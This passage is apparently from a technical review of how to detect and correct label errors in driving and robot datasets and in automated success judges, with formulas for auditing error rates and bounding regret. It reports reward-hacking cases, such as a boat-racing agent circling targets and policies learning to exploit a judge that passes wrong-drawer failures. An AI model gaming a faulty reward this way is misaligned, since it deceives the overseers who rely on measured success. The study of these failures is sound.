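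*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that draws on nuPlan's recordings, drops scenes in which the human driver's own path scores below 0.8 out of 1, since a low score for a competent driver often indicates a labelling error. This filter can remove scenes where the labels show a nonexistent obstacle in the driver's path. It can't detect a pedestrian missing from the labels, because a missing obstacle never lowers the driver's score.

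A related rule can change the training labels. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examined the code that prepares training data for GTRS, a planner that learns to score candidate paths on criteria such as keeping to the lane. If the human driver scores zero on a criterion, the code gives every candidate path full marks for it. This is reasonable if a labelling error caused the zero, but a driver can also score zero for lane keeping by staying more than half a metre from the centre of the route for too long, perhaps to pass a parked van. The planner then learns that every candidate path in that scene keeps to its lane, even one that drifts the other way.

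These errors matter more as planners approach the human score. The planner in *DriveZero* scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, and the human driver scored 94.8. The human may have lost some of those five points because of wrong labels rather than bad driving. A planner could also gain a half-point lead by fitting errors in the labels.

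## Finding individual wrong labels

A filter like NAVSIM's can drop a suspicious scene, but to repair a dataset, engineers need to know which label is wrong. Rechecking every label by hand would take about as much work as labelling by hand, so they use software to flag labels that may be wrong. The software compares each label with something it should be consistent with, such as the laws of motion, another camera view or a second model's output. It misses errors that are still consistent with whatever it uses for comparison.

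### Motion and size

Objects don't jump, vanish or change size, so a track of boxes that shows an object doing so must contain a mistake. The simplest checks are fixed rules. In *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a dataset recorded from trains. One flags people taller than 3 m, and another flags properties that should stay constant, such as the type of a mast, but differ between cameras or frames. People had already checked this dataset, yet the rules flagged 35,931 of its 1.65 million annotation elements, or 2.2%. When the team reviewed the flags by hand, they found that six rules had raised no false alarms and the other three were right at least 96% of the time. One false alarm was a construction vehicle with its arm extended. The team did not measure how many errors the rules missed. The software reads only the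 annotation files, so it can't detect a person whom nobody labelled.

Checks on speed work better when the labels are close together in time. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) points out that at two boxes per second, a position error of 0.5 m can change an object's apparent speed by 1 m/s. A car can change speed by that much in half a second, so the error looks like ordinary driving. At ten boxes per second, the same error would look like a change of 5 m/s in a tenth of a second, which is impossible outside a crash.

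Fixed limits are hard to choose for every kind of object. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, learned them from existing labels instead. Their system estimates how common each box volume and speed is for cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles. It then scores a track by the average logarithm of these values. In their example, a truck has two boxes with volume scores of 0.37 and 0.39 and a speed score of 0.21:

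$$\frac{\ln 0.37+\ln 0.39+\ln 0.21}{3}=-1.17$$

One method for finding objects that human labellers missed runs a separate detector and keeps only the tracks that match no label. It ranks the most ordinary tracks first, because something with the size and speed of a truck in frame after frame is probably a truck. In one thoroughly audited scene, 18 of the 24 missing objects were among the top ten candidates for their class. On Lyft's public driving dataset, 69% of the top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for an older hand-written rule. Ranking the least ordinary tracks first finds false detections, including some in which the detector's confidence was as high as 95%. The method can't find an object that the detector also misses. It may also treat a common labelling error as normal, because it learns what is normal from the same labels.

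#### Boxes that are wrong but move smoothly

A track can be smooth and still be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m. Datasets usually give all the boxes in a scan the same reference time. If a labeller fits the car's box to laser points captured 30 milliseconds after that time, the box is 0.9 m too far forward. At a steady speed the error is the same in every frame, so the track stays smooth.

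Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found such errors in two public datasets and one of their own. For each moving object, they searched for the positions, headings, speeds, accelerations and turning rates *X* that minimise a total cost over all frames *i*:

$$\hat X=\arg\min_X\sum_i\left(\epsilon_i^{\text{motion}}+\epsilon_i^{\text{points}}+\epsilon_i^{\text{distance}}\right)$$

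The motion cost is low if each state follows from the previous one at a constant acceleration and turning rate. For the points cost, the software moves every laser point along the estimated path to where it would have been at the reference time. The cost is low if these points lie inside the box and close to one of its sides. The distance cost is slightly lower for boxes further from the recording car, because lasers hit the near side of an object. The method does not change the size of the box.

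The team corrected ten recordings from each dataset. The corrected boxes contained 17.5% more of the moved points in Argoverse 2, 30.5% more in MAN TruckScenes and 28.0% more in the team's own data. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 m from the corrected ones, mostly along the direction of travel, and the gap grew with speed.

These figures aren't an independent test, because nobody had measured where the vehicles really were and the search is designed to put more points inside the boxes. The Argoverse 2 recordings also had the fastest traffic. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because it matches what the timing explanation predicts. In Argoverse 2, the laser points come after the reference time, and the original boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the lidar scans most of the traffic before the reference time, and the boxes tended to be too far back.

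The team also added random errors of about this size to Argoverse 2's test labels. A detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. Real timing errors might not lower the score, because a detector trained on boxes that are too far forward could learn to put its own boxes there too.

### Other frames and camera views

If several images show the same object, a label that fits only one of them is suspect. Fang, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Move to See Better*, used this idea to correct a detector in simulated rooms and streets. When the detector gave an object a very high confidence score, a simulated robot moved around the object and recorded 25 views with a depth camera. The software combined the views into a 3D model, separated the object from its background and projected the outline back into every image. This produced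 labels even for views where the detector had missed or misnamed the object. In one test, training on these labels raised the detector's average precision from 68.2 to 80.2, compared with 93.8 for training on correct labels.

The method uses detections in easy views to correct those in difficult ones. If the detector makes a high-confidence error in the view that starts the process, the error spreads to all 25 views. The team set a strict confidence threshold to make this rare.

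Matching an object across images can fail when something passes in front of it, because its image changes abruptly and the tracker breaks the track into pieces. *AutoExpert* (2025), which labels lidar recordings, avoids this by following objects in 3D. Their position, speed and size change gradually in 3D, so a gap in the detections is easier to recognise as a missed object.

Comparing five frames, as Bai and colleagues do for their object boxes, helps mainly against random mistakes. If the detector chose the wrong bowl in 10% of frames at random, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The vote would not help if the detector chose the same wrong bowl in every frame. The gripper's recorded path could expose that mistake, because the bowl in the box would stay still while the gripper carried the other one away. Bai and colleagues already use this path to describe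 the robot's movement, but not to check the boxes.

A disagreement also doesn't show which label is wrong. *TrackEverything* (2026) tried to remove bad point tracks from a dataset by checking that each point on an object stayed within that object's outline, but abandoned the check because the outlines had errors too. Sudden jumps in the training loss then revealed a different problem. In 16 sequences, the recorded camera position belonged to the previous frame, which moved points by a few pixels when the camera was slow and by more than 600 when it turned quickly. One rule was enough to repair most of the labels because the error was systematic.

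### Disagreement between models

Success verdicts have no size or speed to check, but a second judge can grade the same attempts, and people can then review only those on which the judges disagree. This misses every attempt that both judges get wrong. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the judges' FPRs and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of failures that both judges pass is then, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it:

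$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two judges with false positive rates of 10% and 5% will both pass 0.5% of failures if their errors are independent. Disagreement between them then exposes 90% of the better judge's false passes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both pass 2.2% of failures, and disagreement exposes only 56% of the better judge's false passes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation between language models that judged whether claims were true. It averaged 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same, at 8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates mattered more, so an accurate second judge probably helps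 more than one from a different developer.

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about photographs and estimated that together they were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

Models trained on similar data can learn the same false expectations. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs confidently chose the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. If drawers usually open after a gripper closes on the handle, several judges might mark an attempt as successful even though the drawer stayed shut. Shared expectations like this would be consistent with the 59 attempts in FailBench that eleven models all misjudged. More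 accurate judges may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without correct labels. A judge that accepts both "the middle drawer is open" and "the middle drawer is closed" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that when two language models accepted the same false claim in their written answers, both had also accepted its opposite in 30% to 78% of cases. In the remaining cases, at least one model was wrong without contradicting itself, an error this check can't detect.

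### Confident learning

The second model can also learn from the suspect labels themselves. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed into a general method, uses the labels and a model's out-of-sample predictions, meaning its predictions for examples it did not train on. To get these predictions, engineers can, for instance, split the data into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, then repeat this for each part.

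The method first sets a threshold for each label *j*. This is the average probability that the model gives to *j* on the examples *X*<sub>j</sub> that carry that label:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j\mid x)$$

An example labelled "pass" is suspect if its probability of being a fail reaches the threshold for "fail". If its probabilities reach the thresholds for both labels, it is suspect only if "fail" is more probable.

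The earlier judge passed 90 of 100 successful drawer attempts and 45 of 900 failed ones. If its errors are random and the second model has learned to give every real success a 90% probability of a pass and every failure 5%, the threshold is 0.62 for "pass" and 0.94 for "fail". The model gives each of the 45 false passes a 95% probability of being a fail, which is above the "fail" threshold, so the method flags them all. The count matrix shows this result next to the one the method would produce if all 45 false passes had opened the upper drawer.

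| Judge's label | Random errors: counted as success | Random errors: counted as failure | Upper-drawer errors: counted as success | Upper-drawer errors: counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 45 | 135 | 0 |
| Fail | 10 | 855 | 10 | 855 |

In the upper-drawer case, splitting the data doesn't help because the other four parts contain the same mistake. The second model learns from their labels that opening either drawer counts as a pass, so it repeats all 45 false passes even though it never trained on the attempt it is checking.

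Northcutt and colleagues state this limit as an assumption that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the individual example. The method can still find which classes get confused. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile".

The flags also need checking. On a smaller image dataset, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the flags matched poorly with the errors people recognised. In robot data, a real success achieved in an unusual way could look like a labelling error, and deleting it would remove behaviour that the policy has little chance of learning from other examples.

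### Tracing failures back to training data

Influence methods start from the trained policy's behaviour and rank individual recordings by their estimated effect on success. CriticHack instead checks a reward before training and predicts which kind of failure will grow.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, first run the policy in *m* test attempts and record whether each one succeeded. For each training recording *d*, they estimate how giving it slightly more weight would change the log-probability of the actions in test attempt *j*. Call this effect *I*<sub>j</sub>(*d*). The estimate uses the slope and curvature of the training loss, so it doesn't require retraining the policy for every recording. Leaving out a scaling for length, the recording's score is

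$$I(d)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_j\,I_j(d)$$

where *R*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A recording that made the actions in failed attempts more likely gets a low score, and the team removes the lowest-scoring recordings before retraining.

In one test on a real arm, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upwards if another book lay on top. In the training recordings, sideways pulls mostly had a white background. The policy learned this coincidence and often pulled sideways when it should not have, so it succeeded in only 44% of 25 trials. After the team removed low-scoring recordings, success rose to 84%. In another test, the team secretly changed the weight distribution of a bin so that sliding it no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After the team curated the recordings based on those failures, the policy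 lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. A method that kept the most consistent recordings did badly in this test because it rated the more varied lifting motions as low quality.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for a VLA with billions of parameters, reducing it from about 8,000 GPU-hours to 26 for 50 simulated tasks. On six real tasks, the policy succeeded in 60% of 150 trials when trained on all the data and in 68% when trained on the best-scoring two thirds. That difference could be chance, but removing a random third of the data lowered success to 50%.

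These robot tests used human demonstrations rather than automatically labelled attempts, so they show that influence scores can find harmful data but not how many wrong labels the scores would find. In the drawer case, the scores should identify the 45 upper-drawer recordings if a person judges the test attempts. If the faulty success judge judged them instead, it would count opening the upper drawer as a success, and those recordings would look helpful. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead measures each recording's effect on the policy's error on held-out demonstrations. If those demonstrations have the same systematic label errors as the training data, a wrong label can again look helpful.

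### Random and systematic errors compared

| Check | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and size | Finds jumps and odd sizes | Needs a further measurement, such as the timing of laser points |
| Other frames and views | Finds a label that differs from the rest | Misses errors that recur in every view |
| Disagreement with a second model | Finds most of them if the second model is accurate | Finds those that the second model doesn't share |
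| Confident learning | Finds many of them | Misses those that the second model can learn from the labels |
| Influence on test attempts | May miss them, since one wrong label usually has little effect | Can find those that cause failures in the tests |

A check can expose a systematic error only if it uses information that doesn't share the same fault, such as a person's verdict or a sensor on the drawer. The checks that take less work mostly remove random errors, which do less harm, so systematic errors make up a growing share of those that remain. A policy trained on a dataset with few flagged labels may therefore still learn to open the wrong drawer. Estimating how many errors remain requires people to audit a random sample that includes unflagged labels.

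## Bounding the error rate and its effect on the policy

A human audit of a random sample puts an upper limit on a judge's error rate, but even a clean audit leaves room for errors. If the true error rate is *e*, then *n* random labels all turn out correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that a clean audit can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

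$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The judge that Fang and colleagues found to be right on all 100 image pairs could still be wrong on 3% of such pairs. If an audit of *n* labels finds one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*.

For the FPR, *n* counts only failures. To show that the FPR is below 1%, people have to check 300 failures and find no false passes. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 3,000 attempts to produce that many failures. Checking only the attempts labeled as passes is quicker, but it measures precision rather than the FPR.

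Most audits are much smaller. *OSCAR* (2026) presents a model that generates robot videos and uses a VLM to judge them. The team checked the judge on videos of real robots, 50 showing successes and 50 showing failures, and it passed 33 of the successes and 5 of the failures. The measured FPR is 10%, but with only 50 failures the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The error rates on generated videos could also be different.

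### One audit for each kind of failure

An overall error rate may not reveal that the judge passes nearly all failures of one kind. When Luo and colleagues applied Robometer's usual success threshold of 0.6 to attempts from the restricted version of their drawer task, Robometer passed 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures.

A random sample may contain too few examples to reveal such a problem. If a kind makes up 2% of failures, a sample of 100 failures contains two of them on average and none 13% of the time. Auditing each kind separately is safer, and takes about 60 examples of each to put an upper limit of 5% on its error rate. With five kinds, it takes about 90 examples of each for all five limits to hold together at 95% confidence. One useful way to divide failures is by whether they are visible from which object moved, where Navasardyan and colleagues found judges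 reliable, or depend on contact, where they found judges close to chance.

The audit also has to be repeated each time the policy is retrained, using a new sample of that policy's failures, because the judge's FPR can rise as the policy improves.

### Correcting the success rate

Audited error rates can correct the success rate that a judge reports. Solving the earlier formula for the share of attempts that pass, *q* = FPR + *J*·*p*, for the true success rate *p* gives

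$$p=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% passes 18% of attempts, the true success rate is (0.18 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 15%.

The raw success rate is too high for weak policies and too low for strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction at a true success rate of FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 33% for this judge and about 23% for the judge in *OSCAR*. The *OSCAR* paper concludes from its audit that the judge understates success, but half of the audited clips were successes, which is above that threshold. With the same error rates, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 16% of the time.

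The corrected rate is only as good as the audit behind it. If the FPR in the first example were really 10%, the true success rate would be 10% instead of 15%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when the judge labels *N* attempts and the audit contains *m*<sub>0</sub> failures and *m*<sub>1</sub> successes:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

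With 1,000 judged attempts and an audit of 100 failures and 100 successes, the 95% interval is about 15% ± 5 points, and two thirds of the variance comes from the FPR. Auditing about three failures for every success would be better. A weak judge produces a very wide interval because the variance is divided by *J*².

The correction can't help if the judge never reports the kind of problem being counted. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model agents that handle transactions, a judge reported no problems in one batch, so only human labels could bound the true rate.

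#### Reusing an old audit

The correction allows the success rate to change between the audit and the new data, but it assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same. In the drawer example, a policy that copied the passed attempts would succeed 67% of the time and otherwise open the upper drawer, which the judge always passes. The judge would therefore pass 93% of the policy's attempts, and correcting this figure with the old error rates would give a success rate of 104%. That impossible result would show that something is wrong, but a smaller change in the FPR would produce a plausible number that is just as misleading.

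Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes an LLM judge that ranked two language models in the wrong order on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the shared error rates were badly wrong for at least one of them. Separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval widened to between 64 points behind and 53 ahead. A team that compares a robot policy before and after training faces the same risk if it audits the judge only once and uses those error rates for both versions.

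### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error directly. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine *N* automatic labels *f̃* with *n* other attempts that have both an automatic label *f* and a human label *y*:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde f_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)$$

The first term is the judge's success rate and the second is the correction, which they call the rectifier. If the judge passes 18% of 1,000 attempts and overstates success by 3 points on the labelled ones, the estimate is 15%. The 95% interval is

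$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in the subscript. When the judge is accurate, *f* − *y* is nearly always zero, so even a small *n* gives a narrow interval. When the judge is poor, the interval can be wider than one based on the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the automatic labels a weight λ between 0 and 1:

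$$\hat p_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde f_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\right)$$

The data determine the weight. A useless judge gets a λ near zero, which leaves the average of the human labels.

The table compares the methods for a robot with a true success rate of about 15%, using 200 attempts with human labels and 1,000 more with only automatic labels. Each figure is half the width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, calculated from the formulas above. The second judge has the same balanced accuracy as the best judge on FailBench.

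| Method | TPR 90%, FPR 5% | TPR 77%, FPR 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Corrected success rate | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| PPI++ | 3.4 | 4.6 |

With the weaker judge, 1,000 automatic labels add little. Lee, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language models. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to improve on the estimate from human labels alone, even with unlimited automatic labels.

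Prediction-powered inference also requires the attempts with human labels to come from the same distribution as the rest. The simplest way to ensure this is to pick them at random from the current policy's attempts. Human labels on an earlier policy's attempts are unsuitable, even if the judge's TPR and FPR haven't changed, because the size of the correction depends on the success rate.

#### A robot evaluation

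Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the method to test robot arms, with a physics simulator in place of the judge. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team estimated its average score on other objects, with partial credit for a grasp. They tested 60 objects both on the real arm and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. Adding the simulation results reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Real tests alone would have needed over a quarter more objects to match that.

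The gain depended on how well simulated results predicted real ones for each object. The correlation between them was 0.72 in this test and 0.59 for a second policy, for which simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. When the team left out a difficult starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero and simulation didn't help. The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones, so the assumption that both came from the same distribution held only approximately.

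### A pass threshold with a known error rate

The methods so far measure a judge's errors. Conformal prediction instead chooses the pass threshold so that the FPR stays below a chosen limit α. People first label *n* failed attempts, and the judge scores them. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest of these scores, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and only attempts that score higher pass. With 99 failures and a limit of 5%, *k* is 95. A new failure passes only if its score is among the top five of the 100, and if every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the chance of that is at most 5%.

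This works for any judge, however inaccurate, but it doesn't guarantee a high TPR. If a judge scores failures almost as high as successes, the threshold will reject most successes too. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of 99 failures. For any particular set, there is a 90% chance that the true FPR is between about 2% and 9%. A team that wants more certainty can set the threshold at the highest score among the failures. The audit rule then applies again, and the FPR is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

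Policy training breaks exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering is equally likely. Suppose a team sets the threshold on the initial policy's failures, and the 5% that pass are the ones that opened the upper drawer. If training removes all the other failures, every remaining failure passes. In general, if training multiplies each kind of failure's share of all failures by at most *w*, the FPR can rise to at most *w*α. In the drawer example *w* is 20, so the limit rises from 5% to 100%. Setting the threshold again after each round restores the guarantee, but it requires new labelled failures, which become rarer as the policy improves.

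#### Calibrated confidence

A calibrated probability is a weaker guarantee. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate from a VLA's internal features how likely an attempt is to succeed. A small network learns from successful demonstrations to give unfamiliar situations a high score *u*. The team then fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on attempts with known outcomes:

$$p(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a u-b}}$$

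In 151 attempts by a real robot arm, 115 of them successful, the predicted probabilities of success differed from the observed success rates by 10 percentage points on average. The gap was 5 points for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 16 for folding a towel. Platt scaling, the method used to calibrate these probabilities, does not limit the false positive rate. The team also refitted its two parameters for each simulated benchmark with changed conditions, so the results don't show how well an earlier fit works under new conditions.

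A confidence score can be well calibrated and still fail to distinguish failures from successes. In simulation, predicting the average success rate for every attempt gave a calibration error of 1.7 points, compared with 6.2 for VLAConf. But that prediction gives failures and successes the same score, while VLAConf separated them with an AUROC of 0.876.

### From label errors to a worse policy

An error rate doesn't by itself show how much worse the trained policy will be. The usual measure is regret, the true average score of the best policy minus that of the trained one. Let *V*(π) be a policy's true average score and *V̂*(π) its average score from the judge. Let π\* be the policy with the highest *V* and π̂ the one with the highest *V̂*. Then

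$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

because *V̂*(π̂) is at least as high as *V̂*(π\*). If the judge's score is within ε of the truth on every attempt, each bracket is at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε.

This bound is rarely useful, because the worst error on any attempt is usually large. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, considered the same assumption and noted that all their examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. If a judge gives full marks for opening the wrong drawer, ε is 1 and the bound on regret is 2, although regret can't exceed 1.

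What a team can measure is the average error on attempts by the initial policy π<sub>0</sub>. Call this ε instead, and suppose that neither π̂ nor π\* produces any attempt more than *C* times as often as π<sub>0</sub> does. The average error under either policy is then at most *C*ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r-r|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\,|\hat r-r|\right]\le C\,\varepsilon$$

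Each bracket is now at most *C*ε, so the regret is at most 2*C*ε.

In the drawer example, 55 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so ε is 0.055. A policy that always opens the upper drawer does so 22 times as often as the initial policy, so the bound is 2.4. If training limited each attempt to at most three times its initial frequency, the bound would be 0.33. The comparison would then be with the best policy under the same limit, which can succeed at most 30% of the time.

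The two brackets also separate the two kinds of error. The first is large if the judge underrates the best policy's behavior, and the second is large if the judge overrates the trained policy's behavior. A failure that the judge passes therefore raises the bound only if the trained policy produces that failure.

*C* is hard to keep small over a long task. If a new policy makes each of 100 movements 10% more probable, the whole sequence becomes about 14,000 times more probable.

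### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, proves that this weakness is not just a loose bound. The proof covers decision problems with a finite number of situations and actions. If the data include every action in every situation, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but how low it has to be depends on the rarest cases in the data.

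For any fixed bound ε on the average error, a reward model can stay below the bound and still fail. Suppose the situations and actions that a bad policy visits make up less than a share ε of the data. A reward model that gives the maximum reward there and is correct everywhere else has an average error below ε if rewards run from 0 to 1, yet it rates the bad policy at least as high as any other. Large problems usually contain such a policy. If 1,000 bad policies have no situations and actions in common, at least one of them must account for 0.1% of the data or less, whatever data the team collects.

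The result proves that such reward models exist but does not establish how often training produces one. CriticHack is evidence that a milder version occurs in practice.

Fluri and colleagues show that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem. The reweighting rule, with its factor of *e*<sup>r/β</sup> for a penalty of strength β, explains why. For a failure with initial share δ to grow to half of all attempts, the reward model has to score it about β ln(1/δ) above the rest. This adds only

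$$\delta\,\beta\ln(1/\delta)$$

to the average error, which shrinks to zero as δ does. A rare enough failure can therefore take over without showing up in the error.

The penalty helps if scores stay between 0 and 1, because no attempt can then become more than *e*<sup>1/β</sup> times as common, which is 7.4 times for β = 0.5. But the same limit applies to successes, so even with a perfect judge, a policy that starts at 10% success would reach only 45%. Reducing β to 0.11 would let successes make up nearly all attempts, but it would also let a misjudged failure become up to about 9,000 times as common.

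### Rewards that could be wrong anywhere

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that knows some of its rewards may be wrong can achieve very little without further assumptions. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r*, but errors make the observed rewards the same. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest possible. A robot that receives a pass for opening the upper drawer can't tell from the pass alone whether the judge is wrong or the user wanted that drawer.

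Assuming that errors are rare isn't enough to keep regret low. In the second result of "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", only two states have wrong rewards, good states are common, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be wrong, and so can one that reasons about the errors and maximises the expected true reward. Both agents settle on whichever state looks best, which may be one of the two with wrong rewards.

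Quantilisation, which means choosing at random among all the states with a high observed reward, limits the damage. If at most 0.1% of states have wrong rewards, the average regret is at most 0.06 under the same assumptions. The drawer example shows the effect on a robot, although good outcomes are much rarer there. Picking at random among the 135 passed attempts yields a real success 67% of the time, while always choosing the behaviour with the highest pass rate never does. This is an argument for copying passed attempts over maximising the pass rate when the judge has a systematic fault.

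The more complete solution is to get information about a state from a source other than the state itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state from a place known to be reliable, or from more than 2*q* places of which at most *q* are faulty. In the second case, a majority vote is always right.

For a robot, the places could be camera views. In the tray task of Guan and colleagues, only the overhead camera exposes the low hovers, so a vote among the front, oblique and overhead cameras would still pass nearly all of them. With two faulty views, the theorem requires at least five views in total, or one that the team knows it can trust.

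## Correcting the labels and training despite errors

An audit measures how often a judge is wrong but doesn't correct its labels. To limit the harm, a team can change how it uses the judge's output, improve the judge, or add evidence that the judge doesn't have.

### Raising the pass mark

The easiest change is to set a stricter standard for labeling an attempt a success. In VLAW, Guo and colleagues compared their automatic judge's answers with their own labels on 40 attempts and found that it passed too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no.

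| | Judge answered yes | Judge answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The true positive rate was 68% and the false positive rate 44%, so more than a third of the passed attempts were failures. The team then passed an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and they report far fewer false passes. The stricter rule still rejected the seven successes missed earlier, because any attempt with a "yes" probability above 0.8 would already have passed. It therefore missed at least 7 of the 22 real successes, or 32%.

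VLAW could tolerate these losses because the judge labelled imagined attempts, and the video model generated 500 of them per task in each round. The losses still mattered, since the robot's success rate on the drawing task fell when the team halved the number of imagined attempts.

A threshold chosen for one prompt may not suit another, because the same probability can evidently mean different things in different formats. *TOPReward* (2026) skips the threshold and uses the probability of the answer "True" as a graded reward. It reports that adding a chat template to the prompt can make this reward substantially worse.

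Other systems limit how much reward a single error can produce. EvoHIL gives a reward only after the classifier's output has stayed above a high threshold for several frames in a row. With an FPR of 5% per frame and independent errors, three false passes in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries. But the errors may not be independent, because if the gripper hides the object in one frame, it probably hides it in all three. Huang and colleagues propose giving a reward only once, when the score first exceeds a threshold, so that an agent can't collect the same false reward repeatedly. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of true matches still passes. This limits missed successes, but the FPR then depends on the judge.

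No threshold helps if failures score higher than successes. Robometer's published training recipe penalizes the robot for every step until the success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this recipe to attempts from the restricted drawer task and also tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was .152 at 0.5 and .120 at 0.7. The wrong-object failures usually received more reward than the successes, and the higher threshold made this slightly worse.

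### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A team that knows its judge's error rates can keep the verdicts and change what each one is worth. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derive values that are right on average. Let a pass be worth *a* and a fail be worth *b*. A real success should earn 1 on average and a real failure 0:

$$\text{TPR}\,a+(1-\text{TPR})\,b=1,\qquad \text{FPR}\,a+(1-\text{FPR})\,b=0$$

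Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *J*(*a* − *b*) = 1, where *J* is again TPR − FPR. Substituting this back into the second equation gives

$$a=\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{J},\qquad b=-\frac{\text{FPR}}{J}$$

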